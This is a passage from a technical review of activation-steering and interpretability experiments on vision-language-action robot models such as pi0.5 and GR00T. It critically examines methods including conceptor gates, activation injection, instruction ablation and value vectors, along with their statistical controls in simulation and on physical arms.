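| Image patches of the table, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The token that feeds the action output, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The three edits change what the robot looks for, where it perceives the objects, and where the arm should go. They give finer control than a general push for "left" or "right", and they work in situations that the team had not used to choose the features. Blocks are more compact than single features by count (2.15 against 3.5, and 20.4 against 36), but each block contains three numbers, so they take more numbers in total (about 6.5 and 61). The single features also transferred better on the image patches.

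The last row is evidence for fixed directions. That edit adds the same vector in every scene, and it redirected the arm almost perfectly for pairs of objects that were not used to choose the vector. When the target is at one of two ends of a table, a single direction from one end to the other may be enough.

In closed-loop trials, the team edited the features for the object's name throughout each attempt to pick up an object and put it in a basket. The robot completed the task with the substituted object in 56 of 60 trials (93.3%) when the team edited blocks of features, and in 45 of 60 (75.0%) when it edited single features. The difference is a little under three standard errors. A user who wanted the other object could have typed its name, so the experiment is more useful for testing what the features do than for controlling a robot.

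The steering tests copy values from another condition or add a fixed vector. None of them sets a block to a chosen point along its curve, for example to request a half-open gripper. A feature with several dimensions should be useful for controlling intermediate values, but this remains to be shown.

The steering tests include no mean-difference vector. One does appear in a separate experiment on training data, where the conditions are closer to equal. A block in pi0.5 is active while the robot recovers from a missed grasp. The team used it to find such moments in DROID, removed 1.38% of the action tokens from the training signal, and fine-tuned a new model. When an experimenter closed the gripper too early, the new model took 12.93 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.13 seconds without the removal. (The paper's running text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds, apparently from fewer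 trials.)

When a difference-of-means direction selected the same number of frames, reopening took 5.01 seconds, and success on an ordinary pick-and-place task fell to 65%, compared with 100% for the block. But that direction reads an average over all tokens, while the block reads each token separately, so the block's advantage may come mostly from not averaging rather than from its extra dimensions. Testing a single feature from the ordinary autoencoder would have distinguished these explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

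### Filtering activations towards success

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) steers towards success in general rather than towards a named concept. The method requires only a record of which attempts at a task succeeded. A user can't use COAST to request a slower or higher movement, and a gain in success doesn't show what changed in the robot's behaviour.

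The method uses conceptors, matrices that act as soft filters. For a set of recorded activations, let R be their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and the aperture a sets how much the filter lets through. Along a main direction of variation with variance v, the filter multiplies the activation by v/(v + a⁻²). With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9, so that direction passes almost unchanged. A variance of 0.1 gives about 0.09 and nearly removes it.

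Miao and colleagues ran each task 15 times and fitted one conceptor to the successful attempts and another to the failures. They then combined the two so that the result keeps directions which are prominent in the successes but not in the failures:

C_steer = C_success AND (NOT C_failure)

NOT C is I − C, and A AND B is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. If a direction has a factor of 0.9 in the successes and 0.1 in the failures, the combined factor is 0.82. If it has 0.9 in both, the combined factor is only 0.10. At run time, COAST mixes the filtered activation with the original:

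h ← (1 − β)h + β C_steer h

With β = 0.1, the two directions in the example keep 98% and 91% of their size. No factor exceeds 1, so the gate can only weaken directions, and it weakens those typical of success least. Miao and colleagues subtract the average before computing the covariance, so the conceptors contain no information about the difference between the average success and the average failure, the only thing a mean-difference vector uses. They capture the directions in which successful attempts vary and failed ones don't. Progress through the task is one plausible source of this variation, since a robot that gets stuck never reaches the later stages.

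The gate acts at a single layer. In pi0.5, this is a layer of the action expert, usually layer 5 or 11 of 18. In GR00T N1.5, it is typically layer 10 of the 16 in the action network. Because pi0-FAST has no separate action expert, the gate acts in the transformer that generates the action tokens. One version of COAST uses the same gate at every denoising step, and another fits a separate gate for each step.

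The simulated tests used the LIBERO-Long, MetaWorld and RoboCasa benchmarks. MetaWorld has short tabletop tasks, and RoboCasa has kitchen tasks whose layout, objects and lighting change with every attempt.

| Model and benchmark | Untouched | Mean-difference vector | COAST, one gate | COAST, gate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 47% | 76% | 80% |
| pi0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 71% | 84% | 84% |
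| pi0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% | 71% |
| pi0.5, ten MetaWorld tasks | 69% | 79% | 94% | 94% |
| pi0-FAST, ten MetaWorld tasks | 71% | 71% | 82% | 79% |

Miao and colleagues stopped fine-tuning early for the models in the LIBERO and MetaWorld rows, because fully trained models rarely fail on those benchmarks and COAST needs failures to learn from. A fully trained pi0.5 succeeds in about 96% of LIBERO attempts without steering, so the rise from 43% to 80% shows that COAST can partly make up for missing training. The improvement for GR00T is smaller but more relevant in practice, because that model was fully trained.

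The samples may also be smaller than described. The protocol calls for 30 test attempts per task, yet every success rate for pi0.5 on LIBERO, both without steering and with COAST, is a multiple of 1/15. With 30 attempts, about half the rates should fall between multiples of 1/15. The large gain on LIBERO would hold up with only 15 attempts per task, but each attempt would then change a single task's success rate by almost seven percentage points.

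Of the four papers, this one has the most direct steering comparison with a mean-difference vector, because it tests both methods on the same models and tasks. Miao and colleagues chose COAST's layer, aperture and strength for each task and tried four strengths for a sparse-autoencoder baseline, but the main text describes no such search for the mean-difference vector. Success can depend sharply on strength, as Hong and colleagues found with their constant push, so part of the gap in the table could come from unequal tuning.

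The method also needs more than 15 rollouts for that search, because testing a setting requires new attempts with the gate switched on. Miao and colleagues shorten the search with a rule that uses the conceptors to choose which 3 to 8% of the settings to test. This keeps 93% of the full search's performance.

The paper also reports that applying a conceptor from one task to another often helped, especially when the two tasks' failures occupied similar parts of the activation space. The correlation between this similarity and the improvement was modest (0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa), and some of the underlying numbers can't be right. For the task with cream cheese and butter, the paper lists an unsteered success rate of 60% and a gain of 80 points from a borrowed conceptor, which would make the steered success rate 140%, so the transfer results need correcting before anyone relies on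 them.

The hardware trials used the DROID platform and a version of pi0.5 that had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations of the test tasks. The robot had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials per task. COAST had the highest success rate on all three tasks and raised the average by 40 percentage points, with the largest gain on the drawer. With 45 trials per method, the average gain is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the microwave task, a gate fitted to a single successful attempt brought the success rate to 46%.

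The hardware trials compare COAST only with unmodified models (pi0.5, pi0-FAST and GR00T), not with a mean-difference vector. They therefore show that COAST can help a physical robot, but not that a conceptor is needed for the improvement.

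## Whether a task direction holds a concept or a recorded path

In most LIBERO tasks, the bowl is where it was in the demonstrations. A model trained on those demonstrations can pick it up either by finding it in the image or by moving to its usual position, and both score the same on the benchmark. A direction computed while the robot reaches for the bowl may therefore represent the bowl, a position on the table, or the movement toward that position. Steering along this direction in the same scene sends the arm to the same place in all three cases.

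A direction for the bowl and a direction for the spot where it sat have different effects only when someone moves the bowl. The first would still work, but the second would send the gripper to an empty patch of table.

### Overwriting one episode with another

Grant and colleagues approached the question with activation injection, which overwrites activations completely instead of adding a vector to them. They let a model complete task A and save the activations of chosen layers at every step. Then they start task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at each step t they replace the live activations with the saved ones:

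H_t(B) ← H_t(A)

In pi0.5, the injection is applied in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, for all fifty slots of the chunk. The backbone still processes the picture and instruction of task B. In fewer than 5% of episodes, task B outlasted the recording, so the injection stopped and the model continued without it.

The researchers reason that activations for the concept "pick up the cup" should make the robot pick up the cup in scene B, wherever the cup is, while activations that hold a path should make the arm repeat that path, whatever is on the table. They observed the second outcome and describe a coordinate-bound motor program, meaning a computation that repeats the injected task's path at fixed positions in the workspace.

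To score an episode, they compare its commands with those from ordinary runs of A and B, using cosine similarity:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The override rate is the share of cases with Δ above 0.05, after leaving out all near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Model | Episodes | Override rate | Rate with near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
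| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | – |

Leaving out near-ties makes no difference for pi0.5, where they are 0.3% of the data. On X-VLA they are 60%, so the 99.8% rate applies only to the other 40%.

The formula defines the rate per time step, but the published rates are shares of episodes. GR00T's rates on the three suites, 85.6%, 52.2% and 33.3%, equal 77, 47 and 30 episodes out of 90, for a total of 154 out of 270, or 57.0%. An appendix also describes classifying whole episodes by trajectory similarity. The 99.6% for pi0.5 therefore means that about 1,960 of 1,968 episodes resembled task A more than task B, not that the arm followed the old path at 99.6% of steps.

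SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injection into its action expert and 25.6% for injection into its backbone. Only the action expert figure is comparable with pi0.5. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA interleaves its two networks, but they also intervened less completely in the backbone. As in their autoencoder tests, they could replace only the feed-forward output, so the rest of the live activation passed through. GR00T's result depends heavily on the measure. Its commands resembled task A in 57.0% of episodes, but its gripper movement did so in 6.7% of the 180 episodes with saved trajectories.

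### Why pi0.5 could hardly do anything else

The action expert of pi0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. After layer 17, only a fixed output map remains, which turns activations into velocities. Once the researcher has overwritten layer 17's activations in every slot, the present scene cannot influence the velocities. The backbone still processes the picture of scene B, but the injection replaces the activations that carry the picture's effect on the expert.

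An appendix by Grant and colleagues spells out the consequence. With all ten velocities fixed, the flow-matching steps add up to

finished command = recorded command + (new noise − recorded noise)

Reusing the recorded noise as well made the model's output match the recorded command exactly, so injection at these layers indirectly plays back a recording. A policy with a perfect understanding of bowls would score just as high, because the injection bypasses that understanding. The 99.6% score shows that the last layers contain the movement, which they must, but gives very little evidence about how the model chose it.

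The control experiments fit the explanation that steering plays back a recorded path. Random vectors of the same length gave an override rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, which is about chance, as expected if a random vector contains no path to play back. Cutting the fine-tuning data from 1,693 demonstrations to 168 left the task direction's override rate at 54 out of 54. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the binding doesn't depend on the amount of data, but playback wouldn't depend on it either.

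They also blended the recorded and live activations at both layers, with a share α for the recording. At α = 0.25, 4 of 35 episodes resembled task A, and at 0.5, 34 of 35 did. If layer 17 mostly passes on what it receives, blending at both layers makes the recording's share of the output 1 − (1 − α)², which is 44% in the first case and 75% in the second. The switch would then happen at about the point where the recording begins to outweigh the live command. At α = 1, the similarity to the recorded path fell back from 0.71 to 0.55, probably because no live activation was left to remove the new noise.

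The override measure is also lenient. With the recorded steps of task A shuffled into random order, 87.0% of 54 episodes still counted as overridden. Shuffling destroys the recorded path, so the measure must also count episodes whose commands are merely typical of task A, such as commands that tend to move left.

### Trials on a UR10e arm

For the physical trials, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned pi0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without intervention, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They recorded two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, and injected each recording while the instruction named the other task. On the physical arm, they also reused the recorded noise, because leftover noise had weakened the effect and disturbed the gripper.

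| Intervention | Stacking recording, toy instruction | Toy recording, stacking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Each number is a count of the rollouts in which the arm performed the recorded task. In the second column, the arm began every trial by reaching for the toy. In the eight trials not counted, it went off course after the gripper failed to hold the soft fabric.

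They then moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm and repeated the injection 25 times for each task. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on nothing or picked up another block if one was there. When two blocks had been swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

This demonstration is less damning than it looks. An arm that repeats recorded commands from the same starting pose passes through the same points, so it had to arrive at the old position. The runs without injection are the informative ones. Given the ordinary instruction for the task, the same policy went to the moved object, though Grant and colleagues give no count for these runs. They correctly conclude that the fixation on coordinates comes from the injected program, which means the intact pi0.5 used the picture to find the object, at least over this distance. They acknowledge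 that they haven't tested whether the program is bound to the workspace or to the scene, which would require moving everything on the table together.

### What an empty instruction does

A model could also ignore the concept of a bowl by ignoring the instruction altogether. Grant and colleagues claimed this in their early abstract, reporting that vision dominates language completely and that robots succeeded about as often with an empty instruction as with the correct one (p > 0.24). That p-value means only that the test found no statistically significant difference, and a small test can miss a large difference.

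The latest version reports a quite different result. On LIBERO-Goal, replacing the correct instruction with an empty one lowered pi0.5's success rate from 90% to 6% in a batch of 50 episodes, and from 92.6% to 5.8% in a larger batch. The table shows success rates with the correct and empty instructions, in percent.

| Model | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 93 → 6 | 91 → 32 | 91 → 55 | 86 → 57 |
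| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 → 12 | 100 → 96 | 92 → 58 | – |
| X-VLA | 94 → 10 | 100 → 60 | 98 → 48 | 88 → 28 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97 → 0 | 93 → 70 | – | 83 → 67 |
| SmolVLA | – | 89 → 0 | – | – |

The revised claim is that language matters when the scene doesn't determine the goal. All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal take place in one scene, so the image doesn't show whether the robot should open the drawer or move the bowl. In the other suites, the layout mostly identifies the task, and a model can manage without the instruction. The four models with results for several suites all do worst on Goal. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for pi0 when every instruction is replaced by a generic command such as "do something". Success was 2.2% on Goal, compared with 29.2% on Spatial, 30.2% on Long and 43.4% on Object.

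Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On the Object suite, the scenes are the same for every model, yet OpenVLA-OFT kept 96% without an instruction, pi0.5 kept 32% and SmolVLA none. Some models may have learned to rely on words they didn't need, or an empty instruction, which never occurs in fine-tuning, may disturb some models more than others. SmolVLA did as badly with a single meaningless word as with no instruction. The large samples also cover few situations, since the 500 episodes in each pi0.5 cell come from only ten starting layouts, one per task.

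Giving the robot a familiar but wrong instruction avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. On LIBERO-Goal, Grant and colleagues gave pi0.5 the instruction for a different task, without any injection, and success on the original task fell from 91.5% to zero. So the words affect what the arm does, but the model doesn't necessarily interpret them as a sentence. When told not to do a task, pi0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

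The interpretation of the recovery experiment has also changed. When the instruction was empty, injecting the backbone's activations from a normal episode raised success on Goal from 6% to 80%. The early abstract called these visual activations and cited a similar result as evidence that vision dominates. But pi0.5's backbone processes the picture and the instruction together, and the normal episode had the correct instruction, so the injection may have restored information from the missing instruction.

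### Blending two tasks in pi0

If the instruction determines which movement the robot makes, the activations at the instruction's tokens should encode that choice. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) extracted this information from a pi0 model fine-tuned on LIBERO. For each task, Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations, recorded the backbone's activations at the instruction's tokens, and averaged them over all time steps. The result, called the text latent, has one vector for each token at each layer.

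Li then replaced the instruction with spaces and added the latent to the activations. Success rose from 28% to 94% on the Object suite, from 16% to 82% on Goal and from 23% to 81% on Spatial. With the original instructions, pi0 reached 95 to 98%. Because the same vectors are added at every step of the episode, a latent can only select a sequence of movements, not store one, and the model has to infer from the image and the joint angles how far along the sequence it is.

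The latents also combine. For a new task such as putting the cream cheese on top of the cabinet, Li took one trained task that begins with the cream cheese and another that ends on top of the cabinet. The intervention starts by pushing towards the first task's latent T₁ and away from the second's, T₂, and gradually reverses. Li writes it as a mixture of four terms, which simplifies to

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

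with α rising from 0 to 1 during the episode. This is ordinary steering along a difference between two averages, with a strength that falls from 1 to −1. On 20 such new tasks, pi0's success rose from 9% to 83%. The other three models that Li tested without the method managed at most 21%.

A much simpler method, giving pi0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second's partway through, achieved most of this, reaching 69%. The latents add 14 points, a little over three standard errors with 200 episodes each. They also depend on the new task's instruction, since the blended latents reached only 25% with a blank one. Still, pi0 can join the first half of one demonstration to the second half of another, which a model that could only replay complete demonstrations couldn't do.

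The latents seem to be tied to locations. In one of Li's tests, a carton of orange juice stood where the wine bottle used to be, and the bottle stood elsewhere within reach. When both the latents and the text embeddings specified the wine bottle, pi0 went to the bottle's old place and picked up the juice. Across four such tasks, it moved whatever object was in the target's original place 85% of the time.

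Li then tried the Object suite with only two instructions. The target is in the centre of the scene in five of the suite's tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every central target and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every corner target. Four models, including pi0 and OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 86 to 99% of attempts, although the real cream cheese and soup were in the scene. When Li put the target in a third place, all four failed every time. The gripper went to the old place and put whatever it found there in the basket, so these models apparently linked "cream cheese" to the central position rather than to the object.

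### The right adjustment to the wrong object

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested pi0.5 on LIBERO scenes and instructions that they had changed, mostly in ways that required a different movement. In 69% of 381 rollouts, the robot did something familiar, usually the original task and sometimes another task from training. It followed the changed requirement at least roughly in 27%, and its movement had no recognisable purpose in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts, and the two labellers agreed well on which ones showed familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

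Chen and colleagues ran three tests with the Object suite to separate the object from its place. When they swapped two objects, the robot often went to the usual place and took the wrong one, as in Li's tests. When they moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. When they did both at once, the robot tracked the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine rollouts. So pi0.5 goes to the usual area and uses vision to adjust its grasp to whatever is there, rather than repeating fixed coordinates.

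This agrees with the UR10e runs without injection, where the policy found an object 10 to 15 cm from its usual place, and with the basket feature that Ahmed and colleagues saw follow the basket over similar distances. It also helps explain Li's complete failures, if the third place was outside the usual area. The models differ too, since Li didn't test pi0.5. Nine rollouts is a small sample, and nobody has measured the area's size. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with displaced objects and altered instructions, pi0.5 succeeds in at most 38% of attempts after position changes, so the adjustment often isn't enough.

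Chen and colleagues also intervened at a better point than the last layers of the action expert. They replaced the keys and values that the backbone passes to pi0.5's action expert with those from the first moment of a different task, then let the expert run normally. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, against none of 200 controls. With GR00T N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200. Because the expert still computes its own movement, the arm isn't replaying a recorded path, and the result shows that the backbone's output determines where the arm goes.

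None of these rollouts completed the other task. The replacement freezes the picture at the first frame, and a robot that can't see its own gripper approach the object is unlikely to grasp it. The frozen picture also comes from the other task's scene, so the intervention changes what the robot sees as well as its instruction. A second test keeps the picture and exchanges only the instruction before computing the last layer's keys and values. In a single prediction, the change in the command pointed towards the exchanged task's demonstrated path with a cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for other tasks.

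Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Each LIBERO instruction comes with nearly identical movements, so a model can fit the data equally well by looking up a movement from the instruction or by looking for the object. They tested this by adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement, made by mirroring or shifting scenes and replaying the transformed path. In a controlled comparison, pi0.5's success after swapping objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a physical UR5e arm, they trained models on either one layout or four, using 400 demonstrations in each case. With objects in new positions, the model trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, and the model trained on four succeeded in 30 of 40. The four-layout result rose to 35 of 40 when each training step included matching examples from two layouts.

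Path-like behaviour depends on a model's training data, so an analysis of directions in a LIBERO checkpoint may not apply to the same model after more varied training. It may be one reason Swann and colleagues classed so many sparse features as memorised.

### Which changes of wording reach the movement

A third line of work traces the instruction into the expert layer by layer. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching on pi0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The method runs the model once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. A third run uses the altered instruction but takes the output of one attention layer from the first run. The change in the prediction error shows how much that layer passes on of the difference in wording. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they first estimated the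 effects with attribution patching, which needs only one gradient g of the error:

effect ≈ (a_correct − a_altered) · g

The inputs were 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-Long. Synonyms, more general words and mentions of objects that weren't in the scene had little effect on either model. An empty instruction had a stronger effect, and reversed directions ("the left plate" becoming "the right plate") had the strongest estimated effect in the early layers.

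The estimate isn't reliable for pi0.5. Its correlation with the exact measurement is 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for pi0.5, and the two methods give opposite signs for reversed directions in pi0.5. The finding about directions is therefore much better supported for GR00T.

The test also can't show whether either model understands the words. It measures error as the distance from the original demonstration, so a robot that reaches for the right plate when told to will score worse than one that ignores the changed instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this, and they ran no rollouts. The weak reaction to absent objects fits with a model that uses the noun mainly to recognise a familiar task. Wulff and Cangelosi describe their results as confirming those of Grant and colleagues, but they are referring to the March 2026 version, which they read as showing that fine-tuned policies are "effectively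 vision-only". The newer version no longer supports so strong a statement.

### From whole activations to a single direction

The injections into pi0.5's last layers replaced every number in every slot, including the command. Steering adds one vector and leaves the live camera image in place, so the model can still use it to locate the object. The 99.6% result is therefore no reason to expect that steering with a bowl direction will send the arm to the bowl's old position.

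Another experiment by Grant and colleagues supports this separation. In layer 17 of the expert, they identified the 20 directions, out of 1,024 dimensions, that best distinguish four LIBERO-Goal tasks. Replacing only this part of the activation with values from another task left the current task at 100% success in three of five task pairs and 67% in a fourth. Replacing the whole activation reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs. The tasks can be told apart in those 20 dimensions, but overwriting them doesn't redirect the arm.

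A single direction selects a task when it is added early in the backbone. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length and compared the activations with those under the real instruction. They averaged the difference over the instruction's tokens to get one vector per task, then added that vector at layer 2. The table gives pi0.5's successes at the chosen task over 150 episodes on LIBERO-Goal.

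| Instruction and edit | Successes |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, direction for the task | 113 |
| Filler, direction for another task | 2 |
| Filler, random direction | 6 |

This is good evidence that one vector can carry a goal in pi0.5. But in SmolVLA, the goal is spread over the tokens, and the averaged direction failed in all 150 attempts, while separate vectors for each token succeeded in 26 of 50. A pilot at layers 9 and 13 of pi0.5 also found no effect, so the model apparently processes the instruction in its early layers. The edit only restores a goal where none is given, and nobody has tested it against a competing instruction.

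The experiment doesn't show whether the goal refers to an object or to its location, because every object stood where it had stood in training. The closest evidence is from Li, whose blended latents, a similar kind of steering vector, sent the arm to the wine bottle's old place. But Li's model did much the same with ordinary written instructions. Since a direction can't be more specific than the model's own concept, the fault probably lies in what pi0 learned about the word, not in the method of extracting a direction.

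One could settle this with existing material by running the directions from the filler experiment in LIBERO-PRO scenes with swapped objects, once in a standard pi0.5 and once in a model trained on varied layouts, like that of Chen and colleagues. If the training data are responsible, the direction for moving the bowl should send the standard model's arm to the bowl's usual place and the other model's arm to the bowl itself. Robots trained on DROID, where objects have no usual place, allow a similar comparison, and researchers have already steered the choice of object on that hardware.

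## Steering named concepts on physical robots

Most steering results so far come from simulation, and only a few groups have tried to steer a named concept on a physical robot. (The recordings that Grant and colleagues replayed on a UR10e arm contain no named concept, and the gate that Miao and colleagues tested on DROID hardware steers towards success in general.) The trials differ so much in robot, model and controls that ranking their percentages would be pointless. It is more useful to consider what else could have produced each result.

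### Low and slow on a UR5 arm

Häon and colleagues also tested their value vectors in pi0-FAST on a UR5 industrial arm. The model had not been trained on this arm and couldn't control it sensibly, so they collected demonstrations and fine-tuned one copy of the model per task. For height, they recorded 75 episodes of moving a toy penguin into a basket, 25 each with a low, medium and high path. For speed, they recorded 120 episodes of moving a toy seal onto a blue or white plate at slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, and all 75 penguin episodes used the same instruction, "place penguin in basket".

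The steering set for each concept contained the six value vectors whose top ten words included the most keywords, with their coefficients held at 10. The keywords were "low" and "high" for the penguin. For the seal, they were "slow" and "safe" for the "slow" set and "fast" and "risk" for the "fast" set. As a result, half of the vectors in the "slow" set are about safety and have almost no top words about speed. One vector in each of the seal's sets also promotes action tokens directly.

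Each condition had ten rollouts. The "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements, while "high" and "fast" looked much like the unsteered model. Six random vectors at the same coefficient also made little difference, and adding words to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. The paper shows these results in box plots and doesn't give success rates.

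The height trials were closed loop, but the speed trials were not. At every step of the speed trials, Häon and colleagues computed the commands of all variants from the same images and executed only those of the unsteered model. They then measured how far the gripper would have moved between successive commands in each variant. Because the images were the same, differences between variants could not come from the arm being in a different position. The test shows that steering changes the commands, but not whether a robot slowed in this way would still get the seal onto the plate. OpenVLA's stalls are a reason not to assume it would.

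The demonstrations also contained the heights and speeds that the steering was meant to produce. The fine-tuned model had learned a range of heights under a single instruction, and the "low" vectors presumably shifted it towards the lower end. Häon and colleagues designed the trial this way to see whether the model would connect unlabelled variation with words from its language training. The most interesting part of the result is that it did so for "low", since nothing in the demonstrations links that word to the path. But the trial can't show that steering produces heights absent from the data.

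Steering worked at only one end of each scale. Häon and colleagues suggest this is because the unsteered model's motion is already high and fast. If so, the unsteered arm should lift the penguin about as high as in the 25 "high" demonstration episodes. Another explanation may be that "low" and "slow" both require less movement, which any intervention that weakens the commands would produce, whether or not it captures either concept. The value-vector results of Buurmeijer and colleagues in LIBERO also point to this second explanation.

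The random vectors are evidence against mere weakening, but the control is not as strong as it looks. If the vectors are numbered in layer order, as in OpenVLA, then 21 of the 24 chosen vectors are in the last four of the model's 18 layers. Six vectors drawn from the whole network would include only one or two from those layers on average. In simulations by Häon and colleagues, late vectors moved the arm about twelve times as far as early ones, so a random set might do little because most of its vectors come from earlier layers. A fairer control would draw more than one random set, all from the same layers as the chosen vectors. Häon and colleagues used a single random set for the whole evaluation.

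The prompting baseline was weak for a different reason. The modified instruction was "low place penguin in basket", but the model had just been fine-tuned on 75 episodes in which the wording stayed constant while the height varied, so fine-tuning had not taught it to connect the instruction with the height.

### Red chips or yellow chips

Jin and colleagues repeated the value-vector method with a different kind of concept, the target's colour. They used one arm of Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, at a table where the arm only had to approach one of two clusters of chips. They fine-tuned pi0.5 on this task with the instructions "Approach the red chips" and "Approach the yellow chips", and balanced the layouts so that the model had to find the colour in the image. A rollout lasts up to 300 control steps, or ten seconds, and the model outputs a new chunk of actions every 50 steps,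 so it gets a new view of the scene at most six times.

To find the vectors, the researchers read the word lists of the backbone's neurons and chose six neurons for red, using seed words such as "crimson" and "scarlet", and six for yellow, using words such as "amber" and "golden". The steering coefficient was 10, as on the UR5. The instruction during steering was the neutral "Approach the chips". Each condition had ten rollouts. The score was the smallest distance to the yellow cluster minus the smallest distance to the red one, so a positive score means the arm came closer to red.

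The steered runs scattered widely and overlapped with those for six random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction produced a clearer preference. This is the best-controlled test of value vectors on hardware because it used a random control and balanced layouts. The result was negative, but ten rollouts could have missed a modest effect.

A plausible reason is that the method sets the same coefficients at every token, so it promotes "red" as much at image patches showing the yellow chips as at those showing the red ones. Moving the arm to the red chips requires their location, which promoting "red" equally everywhere doesn't provide. Steering toward "low" doesn't have this problem, because lowering the arm's path doesn't depend on which objects are on the table.

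The prompts were about as strong as possible because they were the same sentences that fine-tuning had tied to the two movements. The prompts on the UR5 lacked this advantage, and prompting did badly. Whether steering beats prompting may depend mostly on what the model learned about words from the fine-tuning data.

Jin and colleagues also tried their own sparse-autoencoder features on this robot. They trained new dictionaries on action-expert activations from the physical rollouts, with 8,192 entries for each layer's 1,024 dimensions. They scaled single features up or down and measured how close the gripper came to the cluster named in the instruction. The effect was clearest at the last layer, 17, where suppressing a feature more strongly left the arm farther from the chips. Results at earlier layers were noisier.

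An arm that stays farther from its target may have been heading for the other colour, or it may just have been disturbed. The distance to the prompted cluster can't distinguish between these explanations, although the score from the value-vector test could have. Disturbance seems more likely at layer 17, where a change shifts the velocities directly. Jin and colleagues claim only that the features can affect how the robot follows its prompt, and they leave control over the colour to future work.

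They were also the most explicit about danger. Edits that were too strong had made the arm unstable in simulation, so they limited the range of strengths on the physical robot to protect the hardware and the people nearby. This restricts what hardware tests can show about strong interventions, because researchers may be unwilling to run the settings that would reveal a large effect.

### Handles, bananas and glass bowls

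Buurmeijer and colleagues report the largest effects on an arm, using the DROID platform and a pi0.5 checkpoint without further training. They chose three tasks in which the robot has two options and one is clearly better. It can pick up a mug full of coffee by the handle or by the rim, which puts a gripper finger in the coffee. It can choose a banana or a metal fork for a blender, and a glass or a plastic bowl for an oven. Each method had 50 rollouts per task, and the table shows how often the robot took the better option.

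| Method | Mug by the handle | Banana, not fork | Glass, not plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered pi0.5 | 14% | 52% | 48% |
| Prompting | 46% | 40% | 62% |
| Value vectors | 38% | 64% | 94% |
| Observer and controller | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 14% to 74% is more than seven standard errors, and the lead over prompting is three standard errors. For the glass bowl, the result is 50 out of 50, against 47 for value vectors, a difference that chance would produce fairly often. The comparison between the two steering methods therefore depends on the results for the mug and the banana.

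The robot picked up the mug with every method. In the object tasks, success meant handling the chosen object, and nobody checked whether the robot then put the banana in the blender or the bowl in the oven. The experiments therefore show control over a choice early in the task. A steering vector that stays on for the rest of the episode could interfere with placing the object.

Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to the 50 unsteered rollouts they already had for each task. This required no extra rollouts, and it doesn't bias the comparison in an obvious way, because the steered rollouts were new. But the mug observer learned from only seven handle grasps. The method also needs a robot that already shows both behaviors occasionally. If pi0.5 had always reached for the rim, there would have been no handle grasps to learn from.

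The paper lists no random-direction control for these tasks either. A random push that only weakened the robot's existing preferences would move a choice between two options towards 50%. That could account for the 38% and 46% on the mug, but not for the 74%, or for the rise from 52% to 100%. A push that consistently moved the robot to one side could produce the 100% if the banana always lay on that side, even if the push had nothing to do with bananas.

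Much depends on whether the objects changed places, both in the rollouts that trained the observer and in those that tested it. If they did, a direction that meant "left" would have been correct only half the time. Buurmeijer and colleagues don't describe how they arranged the objects, so the direction may have encoded position instead of the object. Li's simulated trials with displaced objects show that this is plausible. Fifty rollouts with the fork and banana swapped would settle the question.

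The value vectors worked better here than in simulation, where they had pushed the grasp of a wine bottle the wrong way, and better than on Mobile ALOHA, at least for the glass bowl. It isn't clear why "glass" should work when "red" doesn't. If the two bowls stayed in the same places, a sideways push would again be enough to explain the result. If their positions varied, the result is evidence that a word-labelled vector can select an object.

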